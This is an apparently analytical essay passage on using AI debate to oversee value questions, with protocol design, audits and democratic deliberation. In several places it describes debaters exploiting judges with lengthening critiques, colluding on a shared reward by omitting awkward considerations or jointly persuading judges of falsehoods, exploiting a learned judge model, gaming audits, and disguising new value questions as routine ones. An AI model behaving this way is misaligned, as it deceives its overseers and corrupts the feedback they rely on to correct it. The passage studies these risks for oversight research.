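Let *p*(true) be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI system argues for it, and *p*(false) the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI system argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs, ln *p*(true) − ln *p*(false), is 0.29, so the system does better by arguing for the true answer. If the judge believes whatever an AI system claims, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0. That judge will still usually be right when the system is mostly truthful, even though the protocol gives the system no reason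 to be honest.

The formula requires a known true answer, but researchers could adapt it to a value question by replacing "true" and "false" with "secrecy" and "telling". Suppose a judge gives secrecy a probability of 0.7 after hearing the case for secrecy, and gives telling 0.5 after hearing the case for telling. The difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.34 in favour of secrecy. Developers could use this result to see, before any training, which position their judge would teach the debaters to take, though it doesn't show that secrecy is right.

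Debaters can exploit the judge even when they have an opponent. When Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate in 2026, early versions without a word limit failed because the critic learned to write longer and longer criticisms, which the judge favoured. The researchers think exploiting the judge is probably the default unless developers restrict the players. A limit of up to 150 words solved the problem but left the critic less room for nuance. On a value question, that could disadvantage whichever side has the more complicated case.

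Using the DRI as a reward would create a different problem. It is a single score for the whole panel, so it doesn't show which debater deserves the credit. If both debaters received it, they would gain by cooperating to make the judges' answers fit together instead of exposing each other's faults. They could do this by clarifying the disagreement, but also by omitting an awkward consideration or persuading all the judges of the same falsehood.

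Training also requires a very large number of scored debates, and no human panel could complete a long survey before and after each one. So developers would probably train a model to predict the panel's answers, and the debaters could then learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

A safer proposal is to keep these measures out of training and use them for occasional audits, with new panels and cases the debaters haven't seen. Kenton and colleagues also kept their answer key out of training. If the debaters' rewards keep rising while judges learn less or become more sensitive to jargon, developers should stop training. The audits would be weaker than an answer key, because they could detect some kinds of damage but not confirm that the verdicts were right. Developers who kept only the models that passed would also be selecting for good audit scores, so they would need to change the audits regularly.

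### Should people decide value questions without AI debate?

A critic could accept every step of this design and still object to its purpose. If a decision gets its authority from the reasoning of the people who must live with it, an AI system can't supply that authority by arguing well. Flechtner distinguishes AI as a tool that extends human reasoning from AI as a participant whose conclusions carry weight of their own. He thinks current evidence supports only the first use.

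*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) divides online deliberation into collecting people's views, reflection, structured exchange and synthesis, and proposes a supporting role for AI in each. The participants would exchange the arguments and reach the conclusions themselves.

There is also a practical reason for caution. If developers train a widely used assistant on the verdicts of one flawed debate protocol, the same value judgement may influence millions of conversations, and few users will know where it came from. By contrast, a citizens' assembly that reaches a poor conclusion affects one decision, and the public can see who made it.

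Supporters of AI debate can reply that oversight can't leave out value questions. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues observe that human judgements enter every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems. They list "plural and contested values" among five bottlenecks in human supervision. A rater who compares two replies to the wife's question has to weigh her husband's privacy against her interests, whether or not anyone calls it a value judgement. The rater may have a minute to do this and hear no opposing argument, so even an imperfect debate might help.

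This is a strong reply to anyone who wants oversight to avoid values altogether, but it doesn't show that AI systems should decide, or that debate is better than a neutral briefing. The objection is also weaker when a person judges the debate, because the AI systems supply arguments and the person draws the conclusion. The debaters still influence which considerations the judge thinks about, though.

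The two positions could be combined. People could deliberate about general rules, such as when an assistant may reveal a health secret, and debate could help raters apply those rules to the many cases that no assembly has time to discuss. When a case falls outside the rules, or a diverse panel remains divided, the question would go back to people. This is also a proposal. Its weak point is the boundary between applying a rule and making a new one, because a debater trained to win would have a reason to present a new value question as a routine application of an old rule.
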